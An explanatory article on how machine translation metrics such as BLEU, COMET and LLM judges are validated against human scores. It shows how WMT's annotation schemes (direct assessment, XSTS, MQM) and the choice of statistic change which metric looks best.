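# Does Higher Correlation with Human Judgments Mean a Better Translation Metric? How the Annotation Scheme Changes the Answer

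## How translation metrics are tested against human scores

In machine translation, a computer program translates text from one human language into another. Most sentences have several good translations, so a developer cannot mark the program's output right or wrong against an answer key. The direct way to judge the output is to ask people who can read it. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to sort good ideas from bad ones.

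In this field, a metric is a program that scores translations in place of a human judge. Researchers use metrics to compare systems. *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2019) notes that they also use them to set the parameters of systems under development. *Beyond Correlation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) describes three newer uses. Developers discard training examples with low metric scores, generate many translations of a sentence and keep the one that scores highest, and train systems with the metric's score as the reward.

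Dozens of metrics exist, and they sometimes rank the same translations differently. Researchers therefore evaluate the metrics themselves, which they call meta-evaluation. They collect scores from people, called gold scores, and measure how closely each metric's scores follow them. The gold scores depend on the annotation scheme, which specifies who the annotators are, what they see, what they mark, and how their marks become numbers.

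### Kinds of metric

The oldest metrics still in wide use compare the output with a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same source text, and count what the two share. BLEU, the best known, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. At each length it computes a precision: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A cap deals with repetition. Suppose the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the output is the word "the" seven times over. Every word of the output occurs in the reference, but the reference has only two instances of "the", so BLEU credits two and the precision is 2/7. The four precisions p₁ to p₄, computed over the whole test set, then go into one score between 0 and 1:

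BLEU = BP × ⁴√(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − reference length ÷ output length) when it is shorter. Without it, a system could score well by producing a few safe words. Papineni and colleagues illustrate the precisions with two English versions of one Chinese sentence, compared with three references. The good version shares 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 word pairs with the references, while the bad one shares 8 of its 14 words and 1 of its 13 pairs.

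The metric chrF applies the same idea to runs of characters, so a different word ending lowers the score less. Neither metric gives proper credit for a synonym. BERTScore addresses this by using a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. It then matches words in the output to words in the reference by how close their embeddings are.

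Other metrics are trained on human scores as well as tested against them. Their developers take a language model and train it further to predict the scores that people gave to earlier translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two such metrics. COMET-22 takes the source text, the output and a reference, and was trained mainly on human scores from 2017 to 2019. MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters, and was trained on human scores from 2015 to 2023. BLEURT was trained on both human ratings and artificial extremes, according to *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021). The extremes were copies of the reference, treated as perfect translations, and randomly sampled words, treated as catastrophic ones.

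Some metrics need no reference translation, so they can be used on text that no person has translated yet. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, compares the output with the source text alone. Researchers long treated this as a separate task called quality estimation.

The newest kind of metric uses a large language model as a judge. The user prompts it with the source text and the translation and asks for a score. In 2023, Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced *GEMBA*, which did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), simple prompts with no training on translation scores achieved the best agreement with human judges then on record for ranking whole systems. By 2025, Lavie and colleagues could run twelve general-purpose language models as judges from a single template, alongside 36 other metrics.

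### The 2002 experiment

Papineni and colleagues justified BLEU by comparing its scores with human ratings, an approach that later metrics have copied. They used five "systems" for translating Chinese news into English: three commercial programs and two human translators, one of them a native speaker of neither language. They chose 50 source sentences at random, which gave 250 translations, and asked two groups of ten people to rate each translation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One group were native English speakers, who judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other group were native Chinese speakers living in the United States. None of the twenty was a professional translator.

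BLEU ranked the three programs and two human translators in the same order as the English speakers did. The programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the humans 0.19 and 0.26. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the bilingual Chinese speakers, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each correlation is based on five data points. The English speakers rated the native translator clearly higher than the other human, while the bilingual group rated neither clearly higher. Papineni and colleagues suggested that the bilingual judges cared more about whether the meaning was right. Even the first correlations for BLEU therefore varied with who the annotators were and what they judged.

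### WMT

Most gold scores today come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT runs shared tasks, which are open competitions on common data. In its translation task, teams submit translations of a test set and the organisers have people score them. In a second competition, held since 2008, metric developers score the same translations without seeing the human scores, and the organisers rank the metrics by how closely they agree with those scores.

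The annotation scheme has changed several times. Fomicheva and Specia recount that annotators first rated fluency and adequacy (whether the meaning survives) on five-point scales, later ranked up to five translations of a sentence, and then scored translations out of 100, a scheme called direct assessment. In 2021 the metrics task switched to MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) for its main results. In MQM, annotators mark errors and a formula converts the marks into a score. Despite its name, MQM is an annotation scheme, not a metric in the sense used here. In 2026 annotators saw three systems' translations on the screen together, marked errors first, and then gave a score from 0 to 100 (WMT, 2026).

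### From segments to systems

WMT's data form a grid with a row for each translation system and a column for each segment (a sentence or, in recent years, a longer passage). Each cell holds a score for that system's translation of that segment. The gold scores form one grid, and each metric's scores form another. Meta-evaluation compares a metric's grid with the gold grid, and researchers can do this in more than one way.

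System-level comparisons test whether a metric rates whole systems as people do. Researchers first reduce each system's row to a single number. For gold scores and most metrics, that number is the average of the row, but BLEU is calculated from n-gram counts added up over the whole test set. In the 2021 test on English-to-German news, Freitag and colleagues had gold scores for 527 segments from each of 13 machine translation systems. At the system level, these 6,851 cells are reduced to 13 pairs of numbers, with one gold score and one metric score for each system.

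At the segment level, the cells stay separate. Scores can be compared within a column to find which system translated a sentence best, or within a row to find where a system went wrong. Freitag and colleagues instead put all the cells into a single list, so metrics were also tested on how they scored one system's translation of one sentence relative to another system's translation of a different sentence.

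Agreement with human scores is usually easier to reach at the system level, because errors on single sentences partly cancel. Papineni and colleagues made this point about BLEU. If every reference uses "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit for a good phrase. Over a large test set, such errors affect all systems about equally, and BLEU only has to match human judgment on average. The errors don't average out when someone uses a metric to pick the best of ten translations of one sentence.

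### Pearson's r and Kendall's tau

Researchers have mostly used two statistics to measure how closely metric scores agree with human scores. Both range from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1.

Pearson's r measures how near the points lie to a straight line when one plots metric scores against gold scores. Write gᵢ for the gold score of system i, mᵢ for its metric score, and ḡ and m̄ for the two averages. Then:

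r = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(mᵢ − m̄) ÷ √[Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Correlation does not depend on the units, so a metric that runs from 0 to 1 can correlate perfectly with human scores out of 100.

Kendall's tau ignores distances and looks only at order. It goes through every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if the metric and the people put the same system ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. Leaving ties aside:

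τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

Take four invented systems:

| System | Gold score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 78 |
| C | 75 | 80 |
| D | 55 | 70 |

Four systems make six pairs. A scores higher than B and C, and all three score higher than D, in both the human and metric scores, so five pairs are concordant. The pair B and C is discordant because B leads by five points in the human scores, while C leads by two in the metric scores. So τ = (5 − 1) ÷ (5 + 1) = 0.67.

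For Pearson's r, the gold scores average 75 and differ from that average by 15, 5, 0 and −20. The metric scores average 78 and differ from it by 6, 0, 2 and −8. Multiplying each pair of differences gives 90, 0, 0 and 160, which add up to 250. The squared differences add up to 650 for the gold scores and 104 for the metric scores, and the square root of 650 × 104 is 260. So r = 250 ÷ 260 ≈ 0.96.

The same scores give a tau of 0.67 and a Pearson's r of 0.96. Tau counts the reversed pair in full, even though the two systems are close. The reversal lowers Pearson's r only slightly, and the weak system D alone contributes 160 of the 250 in the numerator.

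For each language pair, Freitag and colleagues used Pearson correlation for systems and Kendall correlation for segments. They chose Pearson because they expected system scores to be linear, since a translation with two minor errors should count as twice as bad as a translation with one. They chose Kendall because they wanted a statistic less sensitive to noise in the scores of single segments. Their main ranking of metrics, which pooled three language pairs, instead used pairwise accuracy, which is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human scores do (here five out of six). WMT has since adopted newer statistics. People in the field often call all such figures "correlation with human judgments".

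### From "correlates better" to "is better"

Developers routinely use such a figure to recommend a metric. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues argue for small open language models as judges, partly because these models' system-level correlations with human judgments are higher than those of traditional neural metrics. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) presents its own judge, TransRubric, which averages 0.832 over a segment-level and a system-level statistic on WMT's 2026 data. The best official entry, built on the same language model, averages 0.830, chrF 0.746 and COMET-22 0.736. The team then used TransRubric to rank its own translation systems against competitors, but with two other language models as the judges, so the 0.832 is for a different version of the metric than the one used for the ranking.

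The reasoning in such cases has a gap between the evidence, which is a correlation, and the conclusion, which is about quality. Four premises fill it:

1. The gold scores track the quality that matters for the intended use.
2. The gold scores are precise enough to separate the metrics under comparison.
3. The statistic, and the systems over which researchers compute it, match the intended use.
4. The relation between metric scores and gold scores holds for new systems, including systems that developers have tuned to the metric.

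Conclusion: the metric with the higher correlation is the better metric.

A correlation alone cannot establish any of the four premises. Premise 1 is about validity, or whether the scores measure what the user of the translation needs. A hospital that translates discharge instructions needs the right dose more than elegant prose, so a metric could match fluency ratings almost perfectly and still be useless to the hospital.

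Premise 2 concerns reliability, which is how closely a second round of annotation would reproduce the same scores. If two metrics are at 0.832 and 0.830, their ranking is meaningful only if it would stay the same after a second round.

The third premise is needed because people use metrics for different purposes. A developer who compares two versions of one system needs a metric that detects small differences. When the systems tested range from very poor to excellent, a high correlation may come mostly from the large differences between them. Freitag and colleagues had developers' comparisons in mind when they added five versions of a single system to their 2021 test.

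As for premise 4, gold scores describe existing translations, but people want a metric for future ones, some of which will come from systems that use the metric to choose their output. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives a provisional ranking based on metrics and warns that it may favour systems that pick among candidate translations by metric score. It also says that a human ranking will replace the provisional one.

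## Direct assessment: one overall score per translation

In direct assessment (DA), an annotator reads a translation and gives it a single score from 0 to 100. WMT adopted the scheme for its official rankings in 2017, and DA supplied the main gold scores for metrics until 2021. Developers also trained metrics, including COMET-22, on these scores.

### Five-point scales and rankings

The five-point scales for adequacy and fluency date from the 1990s, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, used them in its evaluations. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, call the definitions vague. A score of 3 stood for "much meaning" on the adequacy scale and "non-native English" on the fluency scale. WMT used the same kind of scale in 2006, its first year. In 2007 it also had annotators rank translations of the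 same sentence from best to worst, and measured agreement under each scheme with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. WMT kept the ranking, for which *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) reports a kappa of 0.37 on whole sentences, compared with 0.31 for adequacy.

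Agreement between annotators did not improve, with a kappa of 0.33 in 2012 and 0.26 in 2013. Annotators who ranked the same translations twice agreed with themselves only somewhat better, at 0.41 and 0.48. Many annotators were researchers with systems in the competition, and they slightly favoured their own systems' output even though they could not see which system had produced it. A ranking also does not show how much better one translation is than another, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

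A system's results also depended on what it was compared with. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, recalls a 2011 finding that a system lost more often if annotators frequently compared it with the human reference, and gained from appearing beside a poor competitor. The number of pairs also grew quickly, from 66 for 12 systems to 276 for 24. Graham and colleagues asked whether anyone could trust a metric validated against such judgments.

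### From the slider to the system score

Graham and colleagues designed DA for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. A worker sees a reference translation in grey with the system's output in black below it, and moves a slider to rate how fully the output conveys the reference's meaning. The slider has marks at the middle and the quarter points but no numbers, and the software converts its position to a score out of 100. Each screen shows only one translation, because an excellent translation tends to lower the scores of others shown with it. Workers cannot go back and revise their scores. They don't need to know the source language, or even that a machine wrote the text.

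In separate tasks, workers saw only the output and rated its fluency. Graham and colleagues used those ratings to break ties in adequacy, since a system can produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

Much of the procedure exists to catch careless work. Each task has 100 items: 70 ordinary outputs, ten exact repeats of outputs in the same task, ten damaged copies, and ten reference translations. Graham and colleagues made the damaged copies by deleting a run of words, such as four from a sentence of 9 to 15 words or about a fifth of a sentence longer than 20. At least 40 items separate a translation from its repeat or damaged copy. A careful worker should give the repeat about the same score and the damaged copy a clearly lower one. Graham and colleagues ran a significance test on each worker's score differences and threw out all the work of anyone who did not pass at the 5% level.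 For Spanish-to-English adequacy, 94 of 319 workers passed. Paying a dollar or more per task increased the share of unreliable workers.

The test compares each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores, not with an expert's. It catches people who click at random, but a worker can notice that a third of a sentence is missing and still overlook a mistranslated legal term. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) cites work by Castilho and colleagues in which crowd workers were less able than professional translators to detect subtle errors.

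Annotators who pass the test still differ in how they use the slider. Some are lenient and some harsh, and some use its whole length while others stay near the middle. To put them on one scale, the organisers convert each raw score x into a z-score:

z = (x − m) ÷ s

Here m is the mean of all the scores this annotator gave, and s is the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. Suppose Anna gives three translations 70, 80 and 90, and Ben gives three other translations 30, 50 and 70. Anna's mean is 80 and her standard deviation is 10, while Ben's are 50 and 20. Anna's 90 becomes (90 − 80) ÷ 10 = 1, and Ben's 70 becomes (70 − 50) ÷ 20 = 1, so the two translations count as equally good. Anna's 70 becomes −1 because it is below her mean.

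Finally, WMT averages the scores over all segments to get the system's score. If the system's translation of a segment has several scores, WMT averages those first so that the segment does not count more than others. WMT excludes the scores of damaged copies from the system's score but includes them when calculating m and s.

Random errors largely cancel when human or metric scores are averaged over a system's translations, but they remain in single scores. Graham and colleagues therefore warn that accurate segment-level scores require repeated judgments of each segment. With only one DA score per segment, the gold scores used to test a metric are much noisier for segments than for whole systems.

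### The case for DA

Graham and colleagues tested DA by repeating WMT's 2012 evaluation of translation between Spanish and English with new annotators. The systems came out in much the same order, but DA distinguished far more of them. Twelve systems translated Spanish into English, which makes 66 pairs. With 475 judgments per system, the old rankings showed a statistically significant difference in 13 pairs (19.7%) and DA in 46 (69.7%). At the stricter 1% level, the old rankings separated 4 pairs and DA 37. Results for English into Spanish were similar. DA also took about half as long, at 25.5 seconds per judgment against 50.9, and cost around $40 per system.

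A judgment is not quite the same in both schemes, because one ranking of five translations yields ten pairwise judgments. Graham and colleagues considered the comparison fair, since annotators probably read each translation about twice to rank it. The gain matters for meta-evaluation because, if the human scores leave most pairs of systems tied, nobody can tell whether a metric puts those pairs in the right order.

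WMT ran DA alongside the rankings in 2016 and made it official the next year because, according to Knowles, the results of the two schemes had a high Pearson correlation. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* also mentions strong correlations between adequacy and fluency scores, which would explain why WMT kept only adequacy. So the organisers justified DA partly by its agreement with the rankings it replaced. This agreement is a good reason to expect continuity from one year's results to the next, but it is weak evidence that either scheme measures translation quality.

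The 2012 systems also differed more from each other than recent ones do. Their average adequacy for Spanish to English ranged from 42.6 to 65.7. *Findings of the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22)* (Kocmi, Bawden and colleagues, 2022) reports averages between 89.9 and 93.9 for all eleven English to German entries, two of which were human translations. For Chinese to English, where WMT still used crowd workers and references, the scores did not separate the twelve machine systems into higher and lower groups. The 69.7% figure comes from systems of very mixed quality, and there is little reason to expect it for strong ones. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes DA as simpler and faster than marking errors, but less reliable.

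### With a reference or with the source text

The scheme described so far is reference-based DA. It relies on the assumption that the reference conveys the meaning of the source, so the annotator does not need the source. In the bilingual form, usually called source-based DA, the annotator compares the output with the source text and sees no reference.

WMT tried source-based DA in 2018 and from 2019 used it for translation out of English. For translation into English it kept reference-based DA, with crowd workers doing much of the annotation. It treated the two directions differently because it wants people to rate only translations into their native language. It could find many speakers of Czech, German or Chinese with good English, including researchers from the competing teams and professional translators, but few native English speakers who read those languages well.

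With source-based DA, a mistake in the reference no longer misleads the annotator, and the organisers can score the human translation as one more system. But because of the split, the gold scores for German to English and for English to German came from different kinds of people looking at different texts. A metric's average correlation over both directions therefore mixes two annotation schemes.

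### Reference bias

An annotator who works from a reference may reward a translation for resembling it. If so, this harms meta-evaluation more than ordinary noise does, because metrics such as BLEU also reward resemblance, usually to the same reference. Suppose two translations are equally good but only one shares the reference's wording. The annotator and BLEU both score that one higher, so their correlation rises for a reason unrelated to quality. A metric that correctly scores the two translations as equal correlates less well with the annotator.

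Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, give the example of a Chinese sentence that a system translated as "But all this is beyond the control of you". Annotators who saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control" gave the output an average of 3.4 out of 5. Those who saw "But you can't choose that", another professional translation of the same sentence, gave it 2.8, and the average was 2.0 with each of two other references. The number of matching words, which BLEU counts, also falls from six of the output's nine words with "But all this is beyond your control" to two with "But you can't choose that".

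In Fomicheva and Specia's full experiment, four groups of five native English speakers rated the same 100 machine translations for adequacy on a five-point scale, each group using a different professional reference translation. Five bilingual annotators rated them against the source. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. To separate the effect of the reference from that of individual strictness, Fomicheva and Specia compared agreement between pairs of annotators, using a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement was 0.373 for pairs with the same reference and 0.330 for pairs with different ones, a small but statistically significant gap. They recommended that annotators work from the source, although agreement among their bilingual annotators was only 0.336.

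*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) disputed the conclusion. It argued that the earlier analysis contained potential errors, and reported a new test with DA and quality-controlled crowd workers that found no significant evidence of reference bias. Two of the four authors, Yvette Graham and Timothy Baldwin, had helped to design DA.

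The 2016 experiment probably overstates the problem for an ordinary test set, because Fomicheva and Specia deliberately picked sentences whose automatic similarity scores varied most between references. They also used raw five-point ratings. In DA, z-scores would cancel a general shift, such as the one from 1.98 to 2.74, if it affected all of an annotator's scores equally. They would not cancel a preference for particular outputs that look like the reference, which is what could inflate a metric's correlation. The group averages show no such link with BLEU, since the reference that led to the highest human scores produced the lowest BLEU score. But averages over a whole set could miss a bias that affects individual sentences.

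The 2022 evaluation allows a small comparison of the two forms of DA. Kocmi and colleagues collected both source-based and reference-based scores for English to Livonian, a language of Latvia with about 20 near-native speakers, three of whom took part. The same machine system came first and the same one last under both forms, but the three in between changed places. With the source, HuaweiTSC was significantly better than Liv4ever (36.9 against 33.8). With a reference, the two were statistically tied, with HuaweiTSC slightly behind (31.0 against 31.5). With so few annotators, this could be chance, and it does not show which form was right. A change like this can still reorder metrics when their own scores are close.

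### Rating whole documents

Until 2018, DA annotators at WMT scored single segments in random order. From 2019, many of them saw one system's translation of a whole document and scored its segments in sequence. Context helps an annotator notice, for example, that a pronoun refers to the wrong person. But Knowles found that the change also made the z-scores less reliable.

Converting to z-scores makes sense if annotators see translations of about the same quality, because a low average is then a sign of a harsh annotator. If one annotator received worse translations, the conversion removes a real difference in quality. Knowles illustrates this with tasks of four sentences. In a task with raw scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 has a z-score of 0. If the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39, and with 25, 50, 75 and 100 it becomes −0.39. A translation's z-score therefore depends on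 the other translations in the task, which is the problem with relative ranking that DA was supposed to fix.

When annotators scored shuffled segments, almost every 100-item task included output from every system, so the effect averaged out. With whole documents, each annotator sees output from only some of the systems, because documents often have more than ten segments and a competition often has ten or more systems.

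Knowles recalculated WMT's rankings for 2018 to 2020 without the scores for human translations, which ideally would leave the machine systems in the same order. Among the 21 rankings based on shuffled segments, the order changed in 4, and the division into statistically distinct groups changed in only 1. Among the 25 rankings based on documents, the order changed in 18 and the groups in 12. Removing the best system changed the order in none of the shuffled-segment rankings and in 17 of the document rankings. Most of these changes were small, often a swap between neighbouring systems.

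In the 2020 ranking for English to German, a system called AFRL stood above one called PROMT_NMT, but the difference was not significant. Knowles then lowered only the raw scores of the human translations. When she divided those scores by 1.5, AFRL became significantly better than PROMT_NMT, but when she divided them by 2, PROMT_NMT became significantly better than AFRL.

Sampling by document caused a further problem, because annotators scored different documents for different systems. In the 2019 English to Lithuanian data, some documents were easy for most systems and others were hard for nearly all, so a system could do badly because its sample happened to include more of the hard ones. Metrics scored every system on the full test set, and part of their apparent disagreement with annotators came from this difference in documents. WMT also calculated each metric's Pearson correlation directly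 from the average z-scores, with no allowance for ties, so even a meaningless swap between two near-equal systems changed the result.

### DA with a labelled scale

In 2022 WMT began combining DA with SQM (Scalar Quality Metric), which is a human rating scale despite its name, for translation out of English and between other languages. Annotators using the original SQM choose a whole number from 0 to 6. In the combined version, they still moved a slider from 0 to 100, but it now had seven labelled marks to give them a shared sense of what each position meant. Kocmi and colleagues made the change because *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had found that the 0-to-6 scale agreed well with MQM, and because their own preliminary tests suggested that the labels made scores steadier across annotators. WMT used DA+SQM again in 2023.

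The 2022 evaluation also dealt with some of Knowles's objections. Annotators rated passages of up to ten segments instead of whole documents, with the surrounding text visible. For most of the larger language pairs, every system received scores on the same passages. WMT hired annotators and no longer required competing teams to supply them. But it still calculated z-scores separately for each task of 100 segments, and the mix of systems still varied from task to task, so a system's score could depend on which other systems were in the same task.

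For six language pairs, all the annotators also scored the same 100 segments. Kocmi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each pair of annotators. The median ranged from 0.16 (English to Chinese) to 0.49 (English to Czech), and some pairs of annotators had negative correlations. The labels on the slider had not produced a common standard. Some people used the whole slider, some never went below a certain point, and some put most of their scores exactly on the labelled marks.

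### XSTS: scoring meaning alone

A single score leaves each annotator to decide how much a clumsy sentence should lose if its meaning is right. Licht and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed that decision. In their scheme, XSTS (Cross-Lingual Semantic Textual Similarity), a bilingual annotator sees two sentences, without being told which is the source, and rates how far they mean the same thing:

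| Score | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 | They share very little, or concern different topics |
| 2 | They share some details, but something important differs ("James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James") |
| 3 | They are mostly equivalent, and only unimportant details differ |
| 4 | They are paraphrases that differ in style, emphasis or formality |
| 5 | They are equivalent in meaning and in style |

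Bad grammar does not lower an XSTS score as long as the translation keeps the meaning. Licht and colleagues worked with many languages that have little training data, and systems often fail to convey the meaning at all in these languages. They also worked with social media posts, which may be ungrammatical in the original. A metric that lowers its score for awkward phrasing could therefore correlate well with DA scores but less well with XSTS scores for the same translations.

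To compare the schemes, Licht and colleagues had professional translators rate 250 social media sentences for each of six languages, into and out of English. Average kappa was 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for source-based DA. The comparison is weakened by the scales used, since DA had a five-point scale instead of the 100-point slider and XSTS had only four points. Agreement also varied widely across the 12 translation directions. XSTS had the higher agreement in 7 of them, but for Indonesian to English its kappa was 0.12, against 0.50 for DA.

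XSTS also corrects for harsh and lenient annotators by having everyone rate the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, for which earlier annotators had agreed on scores. If the agreed average is 3.0 and an annotator gives 3.2, Licht and colleagues subtract 0.2 from that annotator's other scores. Unlike a z-score, the correction does not depend on which systems' translations the annotator received. As evidence that it works, they report that it raised the correlation between XSTS scores and a version of BLEU from 0.80 to 0.85 across language pairs. Because this evidence relies on agreement with BLEU, using the corrected scores to test BLEU would be circular.

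Licht and colleagues also tried a reference-based version, in which annotators compared the output with an English reference on the same scale. For translation into English, annotators agreed more under this version than under any other scheme in the study, with an average kappa of 0.54, against 0.43 for XSTS and 0.34 for DA. But its scores barely differed between human and machine translations, or between the better and worse machine systems, in cases where DA and XSTS scores differed clearly.

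## MQM: scores computed from marked errors

In MQM, annotators mark each error with a category and a severity, and a formula calculates the score from those errors, whereas in DA and XSTS annotators choose the score themselves. Translation companies used methods like this for years before WMT did, and MQM began as an attempt to standardize them.

### A shared catalogue of errors

Companies that buy translations often cannot read them, so they have traditionally asked bilingual reviewers for an opinion. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, note that these opinions could differ dramatically. For example, Korean grammar has many levels of formality, while English has only one. If nobody has specified a level, one reviewer may find a Korean translation very good and another inadequate.

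From the late 1990s, many companies asked reviewers to count errors instead. Two lists of error types became popular: the LISA QA Model, with 25 types, and SAE J2450, with seven, which the car industry wrote for its service manuals. Reviewers weighted each error by severity, so a misspelled "receive" counted less than a missing "not" in a critical instruction. They then converted the total into a percentage. But companies applied the lists to unsuitable texts, or changed the lists so freely that a translation scoring 99% under one version might score 93% under another.

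The industry association behind the LISA model became insolvent in 2011 and left a revision unfinished. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, continued the work in two EU-funded projects, QTLaunchPad and later QT21. The result, MQM, is a catalogue of error types arranged as a tree, with 114 types by October 2014. Users are meant to select only the types that matter for a given job. Because they all use the same catalogue, they can still compare results where their selections overlap.

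MQM lets users choose error types and weights because, under its definition of quality, no single set can measure quality for every use. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, 2013) defines a good translation as one with the accuracy and fluency that its audience and purpose require. Leaving something out is normally an error, but subtitles have to leave things out. Style matters a great deal in an advertisement and perhaps not at all in a manual for technicians. Even a faithful translation can contain an error. If an American manual says that the ground wire is bare copper, an accurate German version misinforms readers in Germany, where the wire has green and yellow insulation.

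The 2013 paper also gave a default formula, with weights from the LISA model:

penalty = (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ number of words

The quality score was 100% minus the penalties. Lommel and colleagues described it as an unresolved question whether these weights were valid in general.

*Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2014) reports the first published test of MQM on machine translation. Nine translation companies annotated nearly acceptable translations, some from WMT and some from their own customers' work. Four of the 21 error types accounted for 59% of the errors: mistranslation, function words (such as articles and prepositions), word order and terminology. Annotators could not tell all the types apart, and their agreement on individual words was only fair, with an average kappa of 0.30.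 Spans marked "mistranslation" averaged 2.13 words, and those marked "terminology" averaged 1.42. Annotators seemed to choose between the two types by length, whether or not the words were technical terms. The researchers merged the two types.

### The "platinum standard"

*Experts, Errors, and Context*, a 2021 paper from Google Research, adapted MQM for testing translation systems and metrics. It objected to schemes like DA because a single score hides the judgments behind it, such as how an annotator weighed a slight inaccuracy against more natural wording. Two annotators may notice the same errors and give different scores, or give the same score for different reasons.

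The team argued that any score or ranking rests, at least implicitly, on the errors and imperfections the annotator noticed, which would make the list of errors more basic than the score. Researchers can calculate many different gold scores from one list, depending on which errors matter for a particular use, so the team called the list a "platinum standard". For example, a hospital could count only accuracy errors, or a publisher could give style errors more weight, without new annotations. The team released its more than 100,000 annotations so that others could calculate their own scores.

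The practical benefit does not depend on whether people judge translations by their errors. They may also value merits, such as a well-turned phrase, that a list of errors leaves out. But WMT's main rankings of metrics have not used this benefit. They have relied on one fixed set of weights per language pair, so in practice a metric is still compared with a single gold score for each translation.

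### What annotators mark

The Google team re-annotated translations of 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from WMT's 2020 competition. Each segment had ten translations, two or three of them by humans. Each language pair had six annotators, all professional translators and native speakers of the target language, and three of them annotated each segment.

The translators read whole documents in order, with the source text alongside, and could go back to revise earlier segments. If a phrase looked doubtful on its own but was right in the document, they left it alone. If it would be acceptable elsewhere but was wrong in this document, they marked it. For each error they highlighted the words concerned (in the source text, if the translation had left something out) and chose a category:

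| Category | Errors it includes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Additions, omissions, mistranslations, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Terms that do not fit the context, or inconsistent use of terms |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for names, dates, times, currencies, addresses or telephone numbers |
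| Non-translation | A whole segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors |

There was also a category for other errors, and one for mistakes in the source text, which did not affect the score.

The translators then assigned each error a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error, but it would not mislead them. The "neutral" level is for personal preferences. The team dropped MQM's "critical" level because whether an error is disastrous depends on how the translation is used, and the team expected annotators of general text to disagree about which errors were critical.

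Two separately mistranslated words count as two errors, but if one stretch of text has several errors, only the most severe counts. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more.

### From marks to a score

Each error adds points, so a lower score is better:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error, except punctuation | 1 |
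| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

The points for a segment total between 0 and 25. The segment's score is the average of its annotators' totals, and a system's score is the average over its segments. Minor punctuation errors, such as those in spacing or the style of quotation marks, add little to the total because they don't affect the meaning and are easy to correct with software. If a missing comma changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", the error is major and adds five points.

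For example, suppose a medicine leaflet should read "Take one tablet daily with a large glass of water, and do not drink alcohol during the whole treatment period." A system produces "Take one tablets daily with a large glass of water , and drink alcohol while the whole treatment period." The missing "do not" is a major error (5 points), "tablets" and "while" are minor errors (1 point each), and the space before the comma is a minor punctuation error (0.1 points). The score is the total, 7.1.

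For WMT's 2021 test of metrics, Freitag and colleagues used this scheme for German and Chinese. For English to Russian, they used annotations from the translation company Unbabel, which has its own formula:

MQM = 100 × (1 − (10 × critical + 5 × major + minor) ÷ tokens)

Tokens are words and punctuation marks, and a higher score is better here. Unbabel's scheme has no neutral level and no limit on the number of errors, and a minor punctuation error counts as much as any other minor error. The leaflet sentence has 20 tokens, one major error and three minor ones, so it scores 100 × (1 − 8 ÷ 20) = 60. If the annotator marks the missing "do not" as critical because it could harm a patient, the score falls to 100 × (1 − 13 ÷ 20) = 35. If the original four errors occur in a 40-token segment, the score is 80. Under Google's scheme, the score is 7.1 in all three cases.

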